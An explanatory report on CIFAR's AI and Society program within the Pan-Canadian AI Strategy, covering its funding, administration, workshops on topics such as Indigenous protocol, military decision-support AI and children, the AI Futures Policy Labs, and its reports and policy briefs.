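# CIFAR's AI and Society program within the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

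## What is the AI and Society program, and who pays for it?

The AI and Society program is a series of meetings and publications about the effects of artificial intelligence on society. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, has run it since 2017. Researchers, lawyers, public officials and others meet to discuss an ethical, legal, economic or political question that AI raises, and CIFAR turns many of the discussions into reports or short policy briefs. The federal government pays for the program through the much larger Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The strategy's main purposes have been to attract and keep AI researchers and, since 2021, to get businesses to use AI.

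### CIFAR

CIFAR is a non-profit and registered charity, founded in 1982 and based in Toronto. It runs no laboratories. It usually chooses a hard question, appoints researchers from several disciplines and countries to a program on it, and pays for them to meet over a five-year term while they keep working at their home universities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department responsible for both CIFAR's core grant and the Strategy. An evaluation of the department's funding to CIFAR (ISED, 2022) contrasts CIFAR's approach with that of Canada's three federal granting councils, which mostly pay for the research itself, including salaries and equipment. It reports that the councils had about $3.6 billion a year for this, roughly a hundred times CIFAR's budget. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

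CIFAR has worked on AI almost since its founding. In 1983 it launched a research program called Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society, which CIFAR credits in its 2024-2025 impact report with contributing to early breakthroughs in the field. That scientific research program began decades before the AI and Society program and was separate from it, despite the similar name. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind most current AI, both held CIFAR positions. This history made CIFAR an obvious candidate when the government wanted an organization to run a national AI strategy.

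CIFAR gets most of its money from the federal government. It took in $59.4 million in the year to March 31, 2025, according to *Financial Statements of The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2025). Half of that ($29.7 million) came from the Strategy, and two other federal agreements brought the federal share to about 72%. Provinces, foundations, companies, donors, partner organizations and investments supplied the rest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which leads the Strategy and whose mission is economic growth, therefore funds the organization that runs a program meant to inform AI policy. This isn't evidence that ISED has shaped what the program publishes, but it does mean the program is not an independent watchdog.

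### The Strategy and its two phases

In its March 2017 budget, the government set aside $125 million for the Strategy and asked CIFAR to lead it. The *Annual Report of the CIFAR Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (Strome, 2019) states that the goal was to invest deeply in Canada's early lead in machine learning to keep the country's place in the world.

ISED pays, signs the agreements and checks the results. CIFAR passes most of the money to the three national AI institutes: the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton. They do research with their local universities, train students and help companies use AI. The largest budget item is the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, researchers whom an institute nominates and CIFAR approves for five years of funding. They spend much of it on graduate students. ISED put the Chairs' intended share of first-phase funding at $86.5 million, or 69%.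 There were 143 Chairs by May 2026, according to The Logic (2026), a Canadian business news outlet.

The government renewed the Strategy in 2021 with $443.8 million for 2021 to 2031. ISED's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* divides this second phase into commercialization, standards, and talent and research. CIFAR led all of the first phase but administers only the talent and research work in the second. The second phase also provides $125 million for industry clusters, $60 million for the institutes to help businesses, $40 million for computing capacity and $8.6 million for technical standards. The government's 2024 Fall Economic Statement added $174 million.

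This arrangement has no separate pillar for AI's effects on society. For the first phase, ISED had counted the AI and Society program as one of four pillars of CIFAR's work, along with the institutes, the Chairs and a national program of training and events. The department's current page includes a line about understanding the effects of AI in its summary of the first phase, but not in its summary of the second.

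Official documents put CIFAR's share of the second phase at $160 million, $162.2 million or $208 million. The $208 million covers two agreements, which CIFAR lists separately in its accounts. One is worth $160 million over ten years and pays for the Strategy, including the AI and Society program. The other is worth $48 million over five years and pays for CIFAR's core research programs, on subjects from quantum materials to fungi. The $162.2 million is the amount for the Strategy work in the 2021 budget, $2.2 million more than CIFAR's agreement. The likeliest explanation is that ISED kept the difference for its own costs, though this is a guess. It would also explain why the sums for the various delivery organizations in ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) add up to $441.6 million, exactly $2.2 million less than the headline total.

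### What CIFAR set the program up to do

The program held its first event in fiscal year 2017-18. In its impact report on the Strategy, CIFAR (2020) described the program's purpose as developing "global thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, and closing the gap between powerful technologies and the policies meant to keep their use responsible.

ISED's logic model, a chart that links a program's activities to the results the department expects from them, sets more specific and modest goals than the vague term "thought leadership" suggests. In the short term, participants should better understand the emerging implications of AI. In the medium term, there should be new insights about those implications. The model includes new policies and practices only as something that the communities around CIFAR's work in general might begin to develop, so the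 program could succeed under its own plan without changing any regulations.

ISED listed four components of the program in 2022. Workshops bring together experts from different disciplines, sectors and countries to discuss a topic such as AI in medicine or the climate crisis. AI Futures Policy Labs teach people who work in public policy about AI. Solution Networks are teams from several disciplines and sectors that design and try out a responsible AI solution. CIFAR and the International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in developing countries, put out the first call for these teams in September 2020. The fourth component is *Building an AI World*, a pair of reports that surveyed the AI strategies of governments around the world in 2018 and 2020. CIFAR later added case studies on the law and ethics of medical AI and, in 2023, policy briefs called AI Insights.

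Most of this is cheap by the standards of research funding, since a workshop needs travel, a room, staff time and somebody to write the report. The costs are also easy to share. CIFAR listed nine institutional partners for the program in its 2020 report, including UK Research and Innovation, the French national research centre CNRS, the RAND Corporation and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The list gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much cash, if any, the partners contributed.

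### How much of the money reaches the program

Federal figures give only an upper limit on the program's funding in the first phase. ISED found that 93% of the Strategy's money had gone to the national AI institutes, and that CIFAR had kept 7% for administration, coordination and the AI and Society program together. Seven percent of $125 million is $8.75 million for the whole phase, and the program must have had a good deal less, because CIFAR also had to pay for running the Strategy from that sum. ISED's percentage covers the period up to March 2021, when CIFAR had booked only $66.1 million of the $125 million. Seven percent of $66.1 million is about $4.6 million.

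More recent years have an actual line. In the notes to its audited accounts, CIFAR breaks down what it spent on the Strategy:

| Item | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | Share of 2024-25 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs program | $17,508,000 | $20,687,000 | 68% |
| Support for institutions | $6,000,000 | $6,006,000 | 20% |
| National activities | $1,755,000 | $1,441,000 | 5% |
| AI secretariat | $1,190,000 | $1,290,000 | 4% |
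| AI & Society | $1,236,000 | $874,000 | 3% |
| Total | $27,689,000 | $30,298,000 | 100% |

The program cost about $1.2 million in one year and $874,000 in the next, a 29% fall, while spending on the whole Strategy rose 9%. These figures are what CIFAR spent, not a budget set in advance. The notes do not define the "AI & Society" line, so grants to Solution Networks, for instance, could fall under it or under "National activities".

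The same table allows a rough estimate of the program's first-phase budget. The secretariat and AI & Society lines together roughly correspond to what CIFAR kept back in the first phase, and in 2024-25 they again came to 7% of the total. The program received 51% of that combined amount in 2023-24 and 40% in 2024-25. If the split was similar in the first phase, the program had somewhere between $3.5 million and $4.5 million for the entire phase. This estimate relies on only two years of data, and the true figure could be well outside that range.

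In 2024, the government announced $27 million for CIFAR's newer AI safety research program, under a five-year agreement. Although that program had barely started in 2024-25, CIFAR spent $1.6 million on it that year, nearly twice what it spent on AI and Society.

CIFAR also uses other money for some of its work on responsible AI. CIFAR staff and others told the department's evaluators that international engagement on AI had become essential, especially on responsible development, but that the second phase had not fully foreseen or funded it. ISED reported in 2025 that CIFAR and the other participating institutions had therefore "cross-subsidized" this engagement from their own budgets. It is unknown how much of this money, if any, went to AI and Society events.

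### Who runs it

Elissa Strome wrote the Strategy's first annual report in 2019, and the 2020 report lists her as the Strategy's executive director. Alan Bernstein was CIFAR's president and chief executive at that time. Stephen Toope has since taken over from him.

The program's page on CIFAR's site names no head and lists only a general contact for the Strategy. Outside academics and researchers from CIFAR's other programs led individual workshops. For example, Amy Luers of Future Earth, a sustainability research network, led one on climate, and Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia University co-led another on Indigenous approaches to AI. It is hard to find out who chose the workshop topics, even though the workshop leaders are fairly easy to identify.

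### Where the program stands in 2026

In July 2026, CIFAR still stated on its *AI & Society* page that it "convenes interdisciplinary meetings" and makes reports of many of them available to policymakers and the public. But the newest item on its *AI & Society Publications* page was a brief about children and AI from April 24, 2024, and its organization-wide list, *Publications & Reports*, had nothing later under the AI and Society heading.

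CIFAR's accounts are the best evidence that the program continued after spring 2024. CIFAR spent $874,000 on AI and Society in the fiscal year that began on April 1, 2024, about three weeks before the brief came out. The money may have gone to meetings that didn't produce reports, existing projects, or just salaries.

CIFAR's news archive for the Strategy lists a related piece, "Data Communities for Inclusion", directly above the announcement of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The archive seems to run from newest to oldest, which would make that piece more recent than the last brief. CIFAR's *AI and Society* archive page includes the program's briefs and case studies along with profiles of AI safety researchers at Mila and the Vector Institute, so CIFAR now uses the label for more than the program's own output.

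The program's standing has clearly changed. In July 2026, CIFAR's main page for the Strategy, *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, did not include AI and Society in its list of programs. The list included the Chairs, AI safety research, Solution Networks, short-term grants, training, computing and "AI Insights for Policymakers", which puts policymakers in touch with scientists. Solution Networks, once a component of AI and Society, now had its own entry, as did the AI Insights name. The AI and Society name still appeared further down the page, as a link to the program's publications.

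The six news items at the top of that page were all about either the Chairs or AI safety. One of them, from March 2026, announced more than $1 million for "sociotechnical challenges" in AI safety, meaning problems that arise between AI systems and the people and institutions around them. The AI and Society program used to cover similar topics, which suggests that CIFAR now funds work on some of the same questions through its safety budget. The national institutes also work on part of this subject. ISED counted between 14 and 25 collaborative projects a year at the institutes on the societal implications of AI.

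A revival under the existing Strategy looks unlikely because CIFAR has no uncommitted money left to expand AI and Society. The Logic reported that in May 2026 CIFAR committed the last $24 million of the $162.2 million to 42 professors at nine universities. Some of the money it committed earlier may still be meant for the program.

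## How did the workshops work, and what came out of them?

Researchers proposed the workshop topics, and CIFAR chose among the proposals. CIFAR's announcements of the winners don't name the judges or give the number of applicants, so it is unclear how competitive the selection was or which subjects CIFAR turned down.

### From open call to report

CIFAR opened the first call in early April 2018. Teams of three or four leaders, usually from different countries and disciplines, could each propose a question. The leaders of each chosen team would invite 20 to 25 experts to a meeting, usually for two days, and then write something for policymakers and the public. In October, CIFAR (2018) announced four winning teams, which shared $270,000. Each could receive between $50,000 and $80,000.

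By then a second call was already open. In August, CIFAR had invited proposals for up to nine more workshops, with France's CNRS and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) as partners (*Canada, France and the UK join forces*, 2018). CIFAR managed the call and assessed the proposals. *Canada, France, UK launch research workshops exploring societal implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Farrow, 2019) announced eight winners after a three-month selection. Each could receive up to $50,000, for a total of $400,000 from the three organizations.

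Two of the eight seem to have dropped out. CIFAR counts six funded proposals on its later page, *AI & Society Workshops*, and a workshop on future conflicts in the Arctic that Farrow mentioned is not among them. The pandemic may be the reason, since the schedule ran to June 2020 and the health law team ended up meeting online. Six workshops at $50,000 each would bring the grants for all ten topics to at most $570,000, between an eighth and a sixth of the program's estimated first-phase budget. The French and British partners paid part of the grants.

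The first four topics below come from the 2018 call and the other six from the joint call.

| Topic | Leaders | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous protocol and AI | Jason Edward Lewis, Angie Abdilla, ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, Fox Harrell | Honolulu, Mar. 1-2 and May 26-June 1, 2019 |
| Generation AI (children) | Candice Odgers, Anna Goldenberg, Ronald Dahl, Mizuko Ito | San Francisco, May 6-7, 2019; Toronto, Oct. 15-16, 2019 |
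| AI-powered information and democracy | Derek Ruths, Seda Gürses, Alexandra Olteanu, Joris van Hoboken | Montreal, June 27-28, 2019 |
| Regulating defence and security AI | Kerstin Vignard, David Danks, Paul Meyer, Giacomo Persi Paoli | Toronto, July 15-16, 2019; Santa Monica, Jan. 30-31, 2020 |
| Fairness, interpretability and privacy | Adrian Weller, Nozha Boujemaa, Jonathan Schaeffer | London, June 3-4, 2019 |
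| Sustainability in the digital age | Amy Luers, Mathilde Mougeot, Lyse Langlois, Sana Khareghani | Montreal, Sept. 18-20, 2019 |
| Ethical futures and AI medicine | Heather Draper, Lisa Schwartz, Daniel Racoceanu, Wendy Rogers | Coventry, Sept. 25-26, 2019 |
| AI, recommendations and culture | Ashton Anderson, Georgina Born, Fernando Diaz, Jeremy Morris | Paris, Oct. 4-5, 2019 |
| Cultural and ethical issues in AI | Marie-Hélène Parizeau, Vanessa Nurock, Raja Chatila, Véronique Guèvremont | Paris, Oct. 28, 2019 |
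| AI and health care law | Colleen Flood, Ian Kerr (until 2019), Joelle Pineau, Céline Castets-Renard | Online, Oct. 9, 2020 and Feb. 26, 2021 |

Some of these questions were specific. The culture team asked how recommendation systems change the music, films and books people make, as well as those they choose. The Coventry team asked what happens to doctors' professional values when AI assists them. Every team was supposed to publish something for lay readers, but CIFAR lists no brief or other result for the London workshop on fairness or the October 28 workshop in Paris.

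### Indigenous Protocol and AI

The Honolulu team mainly asked what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) collects the group's answers in fourteen pieces, including essays, poems, a software prototype and a set of design guidelines.

A protocol, in the paper's main sense, is a community's guidelines for starting and keeping up a relationship, whether with people, animals, rocks or the wind. The group pointed out that most AI ethics declarations put human well-being first, and argued that this is a Western assumption which many Indigenous traditions don't share. If people owe respect to non-human kin, a community can reasonably ask whether an AI system counts as kin too. The group worried that engineers who see AI purely as a tool will create something like a master-slave relationship. Anishinaabe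 participants offered a different model, the *oskabewis*, who helps people through a ceremony and to whom they owe something in return.

The first meeting opened with a Hawaiian ceremony. Participants then imagined an AI object that their community might use in 50 to 100 years, sorted their ideas into seven clusters and reduced these to five themes. The second meeting was a writers' residency. Thirteen people spent about a week in two private houses in Honolulu and wrote rough drafts of most of the paper. They had also agreed to review it before publication to keep private any knowledge their communities wanted to protect.

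The paper has seven guidelines. Three are fairly practical: developers should design a system in partnership with a specific Indigenous community, make it accountable to that community first, and let the community control how anyone collects, analyses and shares its data. Under the other four, developers should treat people and non-humans as interdependent, base the rules for AI on Indigenous protocols, recognize the cultural assumptions in all software, and do no harm anywhere in the supply chain, from extracting materials to disposing of them. Hardly any computer now on sale would meet that last requirement if it were taken literally. The group deliberately left each community to decide what status an AI system should have, because it rejected the idea of a single Indigenous perspective. It also labelled the list version 1.

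The prototype supports the argument more concretely than the speculative pieces do. Five participants, all Indigenous, spent five days on Hua Kiʻi, an app meant to recognize an object in a picture and give the Hawaiian word for it. They found that the available software modules relied on non-Indigenous models of how people use language, and that digital dictionaries often contained flaws from the colonial period. The team therefore brought in Hawaiian language keepers from the start. This is good evidence that ordinary software carries cultural assumptions, though it doesn't settle whether anyone should treat AI as kin.

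Three of the Honolulu participants continued the work in Australia. In *Out of the Black Box*, Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) used an Aboriginal kinship system as the selection rule in genetic computing, a method that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. They called the results encouraging. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group says the workshops also led to a research program called Abundant Intelligences, and Lewis discussed the paper at an event described on the University of Ottawa's site. So the grant helped start a lasting research collaboration. But in most of these cases, participants were building on their own work, and in none did a company or government design a system by the guidelines.

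### Arms control for military AI

Vignard, Danks, Meyer and Persi Paoli looked at decision support, a kind of military AI that informs or advises a commander and leaves the decision to a person. Diplomats had largely neglected it, and international talks had concentrated on autonomous weapons. Vignard and Persi Paoli worked at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Danks was a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Meyer had been Canada's ambassador for disarmament in Geneva.

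After the two workshops, *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) sorted the risks by where they arise. The technology may have biased training data or no clear measure of success. Its users may accept its output without question, known as automation bias, or reject good advice because it came from an algorithm. In a war, an enemy will try to fool the system, and several systems may interact in unexpected ways.

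Their most interesting argument is that if officers rely on software they don't understand, a crisis could escalate because of how an algorithm behaves, without anyone intending it. Arms control has traditionally treated accidents as a matter of safety and escalation as a matter of stability, on the assumption that people escalate on purpose. If escalation can also be accidental, technical safety work such as testing could help prevent a war.

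The authors thought a new treaty on military AI was unlikely in the near future and went through the other tools available:

- **Existing law.** Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare. States could agree that it covers decision support.
- **Export controls.** Algorithms are hard to control, so governments could restrict AI chips, the equipment for making them, or cloud computing.
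- **National rules.** A government directive could define terms and assign responsibility at each stage from development to use.
- **Standards.** Industry would probably lead the technical work, but states need to take part if they are to adopt the results.
- **Confidence-building measures.** States could publish their policies on military AI, or set up a neutral international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

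They expected the voluntary measures to have the best chance in the short term, but conceded that they are hard to verify and enforce. This is a serious weakness because a rival state can't use a published policy to check what is running on a military network.

Two of the authors, Vignard and Persi Paoli, have stayed involved in the UN debate. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Unal and Richard (2024) thanked both for their contributions to a UN conference with South Korea. Later that year, the UN General Assembly asked states and others for their views on military AI, and Afina and Persi Paoli wrote a UNIDIR briefing note to help states respond (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). However, Vignard had led UNIDIR's work on autonomous weapons for years before CIFAR chose her team. Persi Paoli, who joined the team after it was chosen, had led research on defence technology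 at RAND Europe before moving to UNIDIR. Because both already had relevant experience, their later roles are weak evidence of what the workshops added.

The problem they picked has become more urgent. In 2025, the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares wrote in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that international talks still weren't adequately addressing military decision-making. It pointed to AI targeting tools reportedly used in Gaza and warned of people "rubber-stamping" a machine's suggestions, the automation bias that the 2020 report had described.

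### Generation AI

The workshops on children started from a complaint about how online services choose content. In *AI & Society workshop explores the risks of AI on children*, Davidson (2019) interviewed two of the leaders: Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and Goldenberg, who works on AI in medicine at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Odgers argued that companies design personalization algorithms to keep people online so that they see more advertising, and don't consider what children need to learn or develop. An algorithm might also use a family's purchases, viewing history or postal code, so children in some neighbourhoods could get worse content than others, especially if no adult is monitoring it. Goldenberg added that young children can't meaningfully consent to this.

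Davidson also noted that there was little research on how AI affects children's development, so the argument rested on a plausible mechanism, with little evidence of measured harm.

The team wanted algorithms that give children equal chances to learn whatever their family's income, and protections for those too young to consent. It also wanted hospitals to share children's health data across jurisdictions without giving up privacy, because the data needed to tailor treatments for children is often missing. These are aims more than policy recommendations, as they don't specify which law should change or who should enforce it. The World Economic Forum published *Generation AI: Establishing Global Standards for Children and AI* (2019) four months after hosting the first meeting. The result CIFAR lists for that meeting is a New York Times article about children and phones. The second meeting,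 in Toronto, dealt with wearable devices and adolescents' mental health.

CIFAR's part in this is hard to separate from that of larger organizations. UNICEF and the World Economic Forum had already met in San Francisco in November 2018 under the same name, and UNICEF's page *Generation AI* names several partners but not CIFAR. UNICEF's plans for *Developing policy guidelines for AI and child rights*, a 2019 session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, included a workshop with the World Economic Forum in San Francisco that May, apparently the one CIFAR supported. According to UNICEF's *#ai4children workshop recap*, a meeting in New York the next month began a two-year project on child rights. CIFAR's workshop probably contributed to this work, but UNICEF would very likely have done the work without it.

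CIFAR returned to the subject in *Responsible AI and Children* (2024), a brief that cites later work by Ito, another of the workshop's leaders. The subject has also become more prominent in diplomacy. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) described children's rights as a headline issue at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

### AI Futures Policy Labs

CIFAR designed the policy labs with the Brookfield Institute, a policy institute at what was then Ryerson University in Toronto. Unlike the research workshops, the labs were meant to teach "emerging policy leaders" enough about AI to respond to it. The two organizations planned one-day labs in Toronto, Edmonton, Vancouver, Ottawa and Montreal. The Brookfield Institute put total attendance at more than 125. The first three labs drew 63 people and Ottawa drew 28, which leaves about 35 for Montreal.

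The organizers changed the format as they went. Villeneuve's *AI Futures Policy Lab* describes a Toronto pilot for 18 people built around imaginary scenarios from 2028, such as a life insurer that sets premiums with data from fitness trackers. Participants asked for real cases, more basic teaching about AI and more people from outside government. By the Montreal lab, which Villeneuve covered in a later report, each group worked on an existing AI system.

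One Montreal group studied Naborly, an app that screens tenants. A landlord sends an applicant a link, the applicant enters financial details, employment and rental history, and the app returns a risk score within minutes. It also uses credit ratings and criminal records, and learns from how earlier tenancies turned out. The group went through the case in several steps:

1. Participants wrote down who gains and who loses, first alone and then together. They saw that a free, quick check helps new landlords. But they also saw that past rental data reflects discrimination, so the app could routinely mark disadvantaged people as risky.
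2. They imagined how such an app might work in 2028 and what it would do to people and policy.
3. After a short talk on existing AI policy, they picked one goal and looked for policies that could achieve it.
4. Each person wrote up recommendations, then joined a new group to explain the case to people who had studied other ones.

The participants deserve credit for reconsidering the app's effect on discrimination, because their handout had described it as removing landlords' traditional biases. They proposed a way for tenants to contest a score, a legal duty to explain automated decisions, and public warnings about companies whose algorithms are not supported by evidence. Some wanted subsidies for apps with transparent scoring, while others wanted the government to build a competing app. They did not have time to estimate the cost of these ideas or choose between them. CIFAR and Brookfield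 said the recommendations came from a learning exercise and did not represent their own views.

Another case was the federal immigration department's system for sorting applications into simple and complex ones. Participants again asked for a robust appeal process, and for enough transparency to earn public trust.

The same broad areas kept coming up across the five labs: the future of work, competition law for AI companies, consumer protection, data governance, public education and consultation, responsible innovation, and regulation. Davidson (2019) reported in *AI Futures Policy Labs engage policy leaders* that CIFAR and Brookfield were also preparing free materials so others could run labs. In February 2020, CIFAR held another lab, on health, with British Columbia's health ministry for 21 people, including patient advocates. CIFAR later announced on its page *AI Futures Policy Labs* that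 it would close the project on April 30, 2024 and take the materials off its site.

### The 2019 Summer Institute

CIFAR and a project at the UCLA School of Law also co-sponsored a much larger meeting outside CIFAR's two workshop calls, the first International Summer Institute on AI and Society (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*). Eighty researchers, professionals and advanced students met in Edmonton in July 2019, alongside CIFAR's summer school for technical AI researchers. After a day of expert briefings on subjects such as policing and facial recognition, anyone, however junior, could pitch a project. The participants chose eight of twelve proposals and worked on them for a day and a half.

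One group studied navigation apps, which save individual drivers time but send traffic through residential streets. It wrote a mock press release for an app that picks the route requiring the least mental effort. The organizers published such results quickly, openly calling them "half-baked". They thought well-founded insights about AI's effects were still scarce, even though there seemed to be new meetings every week.

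### Who was in the room

CIFAR's workshop page lists 39 leaders with their employers and countries. Fifteen worked in Canada, seven in the United States, six in France, five in the United Kingdom, and the other six in Switzerland, Australia, Belgium or the Netherlands. None worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America. About three quarters came from universities, in fields including law, philosophy, psychology and computer science. Two worked for Microsoft Research. Only one, Sana Khareghani of the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, worked for a national government, and no Canadian official led a workshop.

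The wider groups were more mixed. UNICEF, LEGO, YouTube Kids and the MIT Media Lab were due to attend the first meeting on children. Engineers, artists, linguists, historians and keepers of traditional knowledge, most of them Indigenous, came to Honolulu from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. Two senior CIFAR staff members also took part. But the paper's list of the communities represented doesn't include Inuit or Métis, a notable gap for a project funded largely by Canadian public money. The group acknowledged that many voices were absent.

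Public servants were much more common at the policy labs. *AI Futures Policy Lab* (Villeneuve, 2018) lists provincial officials, non-profit researchers, local entrepreneurs and staff from Deloitte and Microsoft among the 23 participants in Edmonton. They were people building their careers, not ministers or heads of departments. The accounts of the labs don't mention any tenants or immigrants invited to discuss the systems that would be used to assess them, and children don't appear among the expected guests at the workshop on children.

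The program thus had two fairly separate audiences. Academics led the workshops and wrote most of the papers, while officials went to the labs and practised on case studies that Brookfield and CIFAR had prepared. Most of the workshop papers hadn't been written when the labs took place, though the officials could have read them later.

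## What did the reports and policy briefs say?

CIFAR published its first report for policymakers, a survey of national AI strategies, before any of the research workshops had met. Later publications examined the law on particular medical tools, and from 2023 CIFAR published short briefs with policy options. Most of them explain a problem well and list possible responses, but few specify who should do what by when.

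### Building an AI World

Other governments soon followed Canada's 2017 strategy with their own. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) counted 18 national and regional AI strategies by November 2018, including Canada's. To qualify, a government needed a coordinated set of policies to make the most of AI's benefits and limit its harms. The United States didn't qualify because it had no overall plan, although it spent heavily on AI research.

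Nine of the 18 strategies included funding, from less than US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2 billion in South Korea. The other nine were guiding documents that set goals for later policy. Dutton sorted the strategies' contents into eight policy areas: research, talent, skills and the future of work, industry, ethical standards, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. Dutton judged how much money and attention each strategy gave to each area. Industry was the top priority in eight strategies and research in seven. Inclusion ranked last overall, just behind the future of work. Canada's strategy was among those that focused almost entirely on research and talent.

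The second edition, *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), used a different method, scoring how specific each strategy was in each of the eight areas. A strategy scored 1 if it only recognized that an area mattered, 2 or 3 if it set broad goals, and 4 or 5 if it proposed specific measures, perhaps with funding. A clustering algorithm then grouped strategies with similar scores. It put Canada's with those of Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which concentrated on research and development. Most newer strategies covered nearly all eight areas, some with specific measures and some without. Governments were least specific about inclusion and their own use of AI.

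Kung counted 28 published strategies by January 2020, up from 12 under the same criteria 14 months earlier. Dutton had counted 18 for 2018, but Kung's criteria were stricter and no longer classed six of those as published that year.

Both editions are good catalogues of what governments wrote, but they don't measure whether governments acted on it. Kung ended by asking whether governments had followed through, and whether the strategies had made any difference to research or the economy. Neither edition ranks the strategies or recommends one as a model, which would have been awkward for CIFAR because it was running one of them. The lists also dated quickly. *G20.AI* (2022), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, put the number of national strategies at more than 60.

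### From the health law workshops to Machine MD

Colleen Flood, a health law professor at the University of Ottawa, and her co-leaders held the two online workshops on AI and health care law because they worried that Canada's rules on patient safety and privacy came from an earlier era of medicine. Michael Da Silva drafted a report on each workshop. The first introduced the legal issues, and the second covered medical devices that contain AI.

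Flood's team next turned to individual tools. Its Machine MD project, which had money from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, joined CIFAR in holding online meetings about one technology at a time. The organizers thought that real cases would help lawmakers more than abstract worries. Five reports came out in 2023:

- The OR Black Box records what happens in an operating room.
- SAIPH estimates a person's suicide risk from social media posts. Mercer, Nunnelley and colleagues (2023), in *Machine MD*, wrote up this meeting.
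- Digital twins are computer models of individual patients. According to CIFAR's *Machine MD* (2023) report on them, the group on informed consent first had to discuss what the term meant.
- A fourth tool predicts cardiac arrest.
- The last is an "intelligent" powered wheelchair.

The OR Black Box is a good case because some hospitals were already using it. Its maker, Surgical Safety Technologies, borrowed the idea from flight recorders. Cameras, microphones and sensors record an operation, and then software and human analysts search the recording for errors, distractions and events such as bleeding. To protect privacy, the software blurs faces, bodies, shoes and wall clocks, and analysts blur whatever it misses. The surgical team gets feedback on what went well and what didn't. In 2022 the tool gave no advice during an operation, though it might in the future.

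Davidson, Nunnelley and colleagues (2023), in *Machine MD*, reported on the meeting, which had 33 participants and covered three areas of law.

In Ontario and provinces with similar laws, doctors must explain a treatment's risks and benefits in enough detail for a reasonable patient to decide whether to consent. If a hospital uses the recorder only to improve quality, it may not have to tell patients about the risks. Participants agreed that it should have to once the tool starts to guide surgeons during an operation. Some hospitals recorded patients unless they opted out, and the group did not settle whether this was acceptable.

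**Privacy.** These provinces generally require consent to collect identifiable health information, except when it is necessary for care. Participants disagreed about whether the recordings met that exception. The clearest gap was in PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, which protects information that can identify someone but not data from which a company has removed the identifying details. Someone might still identify the patient from that data, especially if the disease is rare. Participants wanted new legislation on this risk, more individual control over data and bigger penalties for companies that violate privacy. They also wanted companies to keep enough access to varied data to improve their products.

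**Liability.** Canadian courts mainly look at whether the surgeon was at fault, and rely on competing experts to reconstruct what happened. A recording could settle many of these disputes. But staff may refuse to work with a recorder if patients can use the footage to sue them, and barring that use may deprive patients of their best evidence. The report doesn't resolve this conflict, and most of its discussion of whether courts could see the footage draws on American law. Participants suggested a no-fault scheme, in which the government compensates injured patients who give up the right to sue. They thought lawmakers could learn from the rules for driverless cars if the tool becomes more autonomous.

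The report is strongest on privacy, where it identifies a gap in a specific law. Elsewhere it mostly lists questions for legislators. The group that discussed liability included one of the tool's developers. It argued that the recorder should remain a learning tool and not become a way to punish mistakes, a position that may well be right but also suits the company.

The federal government proposed new privacy rules in June 2022, three months after the meeting. They were part of Bill C-27, which also contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada's first attempt at a general AI law. Parliament never passed the bill.

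### Federated data access

Medical AI, the subject of the first AI Insights brief, needs more patient records than most hospitals have, while privacy and security concerns make it hard to combine records from different hospitals or provinces. Bubela, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proportionate and Risk-Based Approach to Federated Data Access in Canada*, examined a technique called federated learning, which works like this:

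1. A central coordinator sends the same AI model to every hospital in a network.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, behind its own firewall.
3. The hospitals send back the changes to the model, but no records.
4. The coordinator combines the changes into a new shared model and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

This is safer than putting all the records in one place, and a hospital can withdraw its data at any time. However, an attacker might still be able to extract patient information from the model or find out which hospitals took part. The coordinator also can't see the records, so it is harder to notice bad or biased data.

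The authors wrote for health policymakers and set out eight challenges, with several dozen options for addressing them, mostly without saying which should come first. They suggested standard contracts between hospitals, common approval processes, a minimum number of patients for any reported result, legal penalties for re-identifying people, and insurance or no-fault compensation for privacy breaches. Their main principle was that regulators should examine riskier projects more closely and let low-risk ones proceed more easily.

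They based this on 43 expert interviews, a review of law and research, a survey and a workshop with 19 participants. They did not consult the general public and had little contact with Indigenous researchers or organizations. As settlers, they thought it was not their place to make recommendations on Indigenous control of data. This was considerate, but it left out a question that anyone designing a national system will have to answer. The Honolulu workshop had already included community control of data in its guidelines.

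Work on such networks has continued. In a press release, Lifebit (2026), which sells federated data technology, announced a national framework for federated health research with CanPath, Canada's largest population health study. The announcement shows interest in the approach, but a vendor's press release is weak evidence that it works.

### AI's environmental footprint

*Towards Measuring and Mitigating the Environmental Impacts of Large Language Models* (Luccioni, 2023) gave governments, regulators and developers basic steps for measuring and reducing the environmental effects of the systems behind chatbots over their whole life, from making the chips to running the finished product. CIFAR's *Generative AI doesn't have to generate climate disaster* (2023) quoted Luccioni, the climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, as excited about what the models could do for science but worried that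 their climate impact could be "immense" without oversight.

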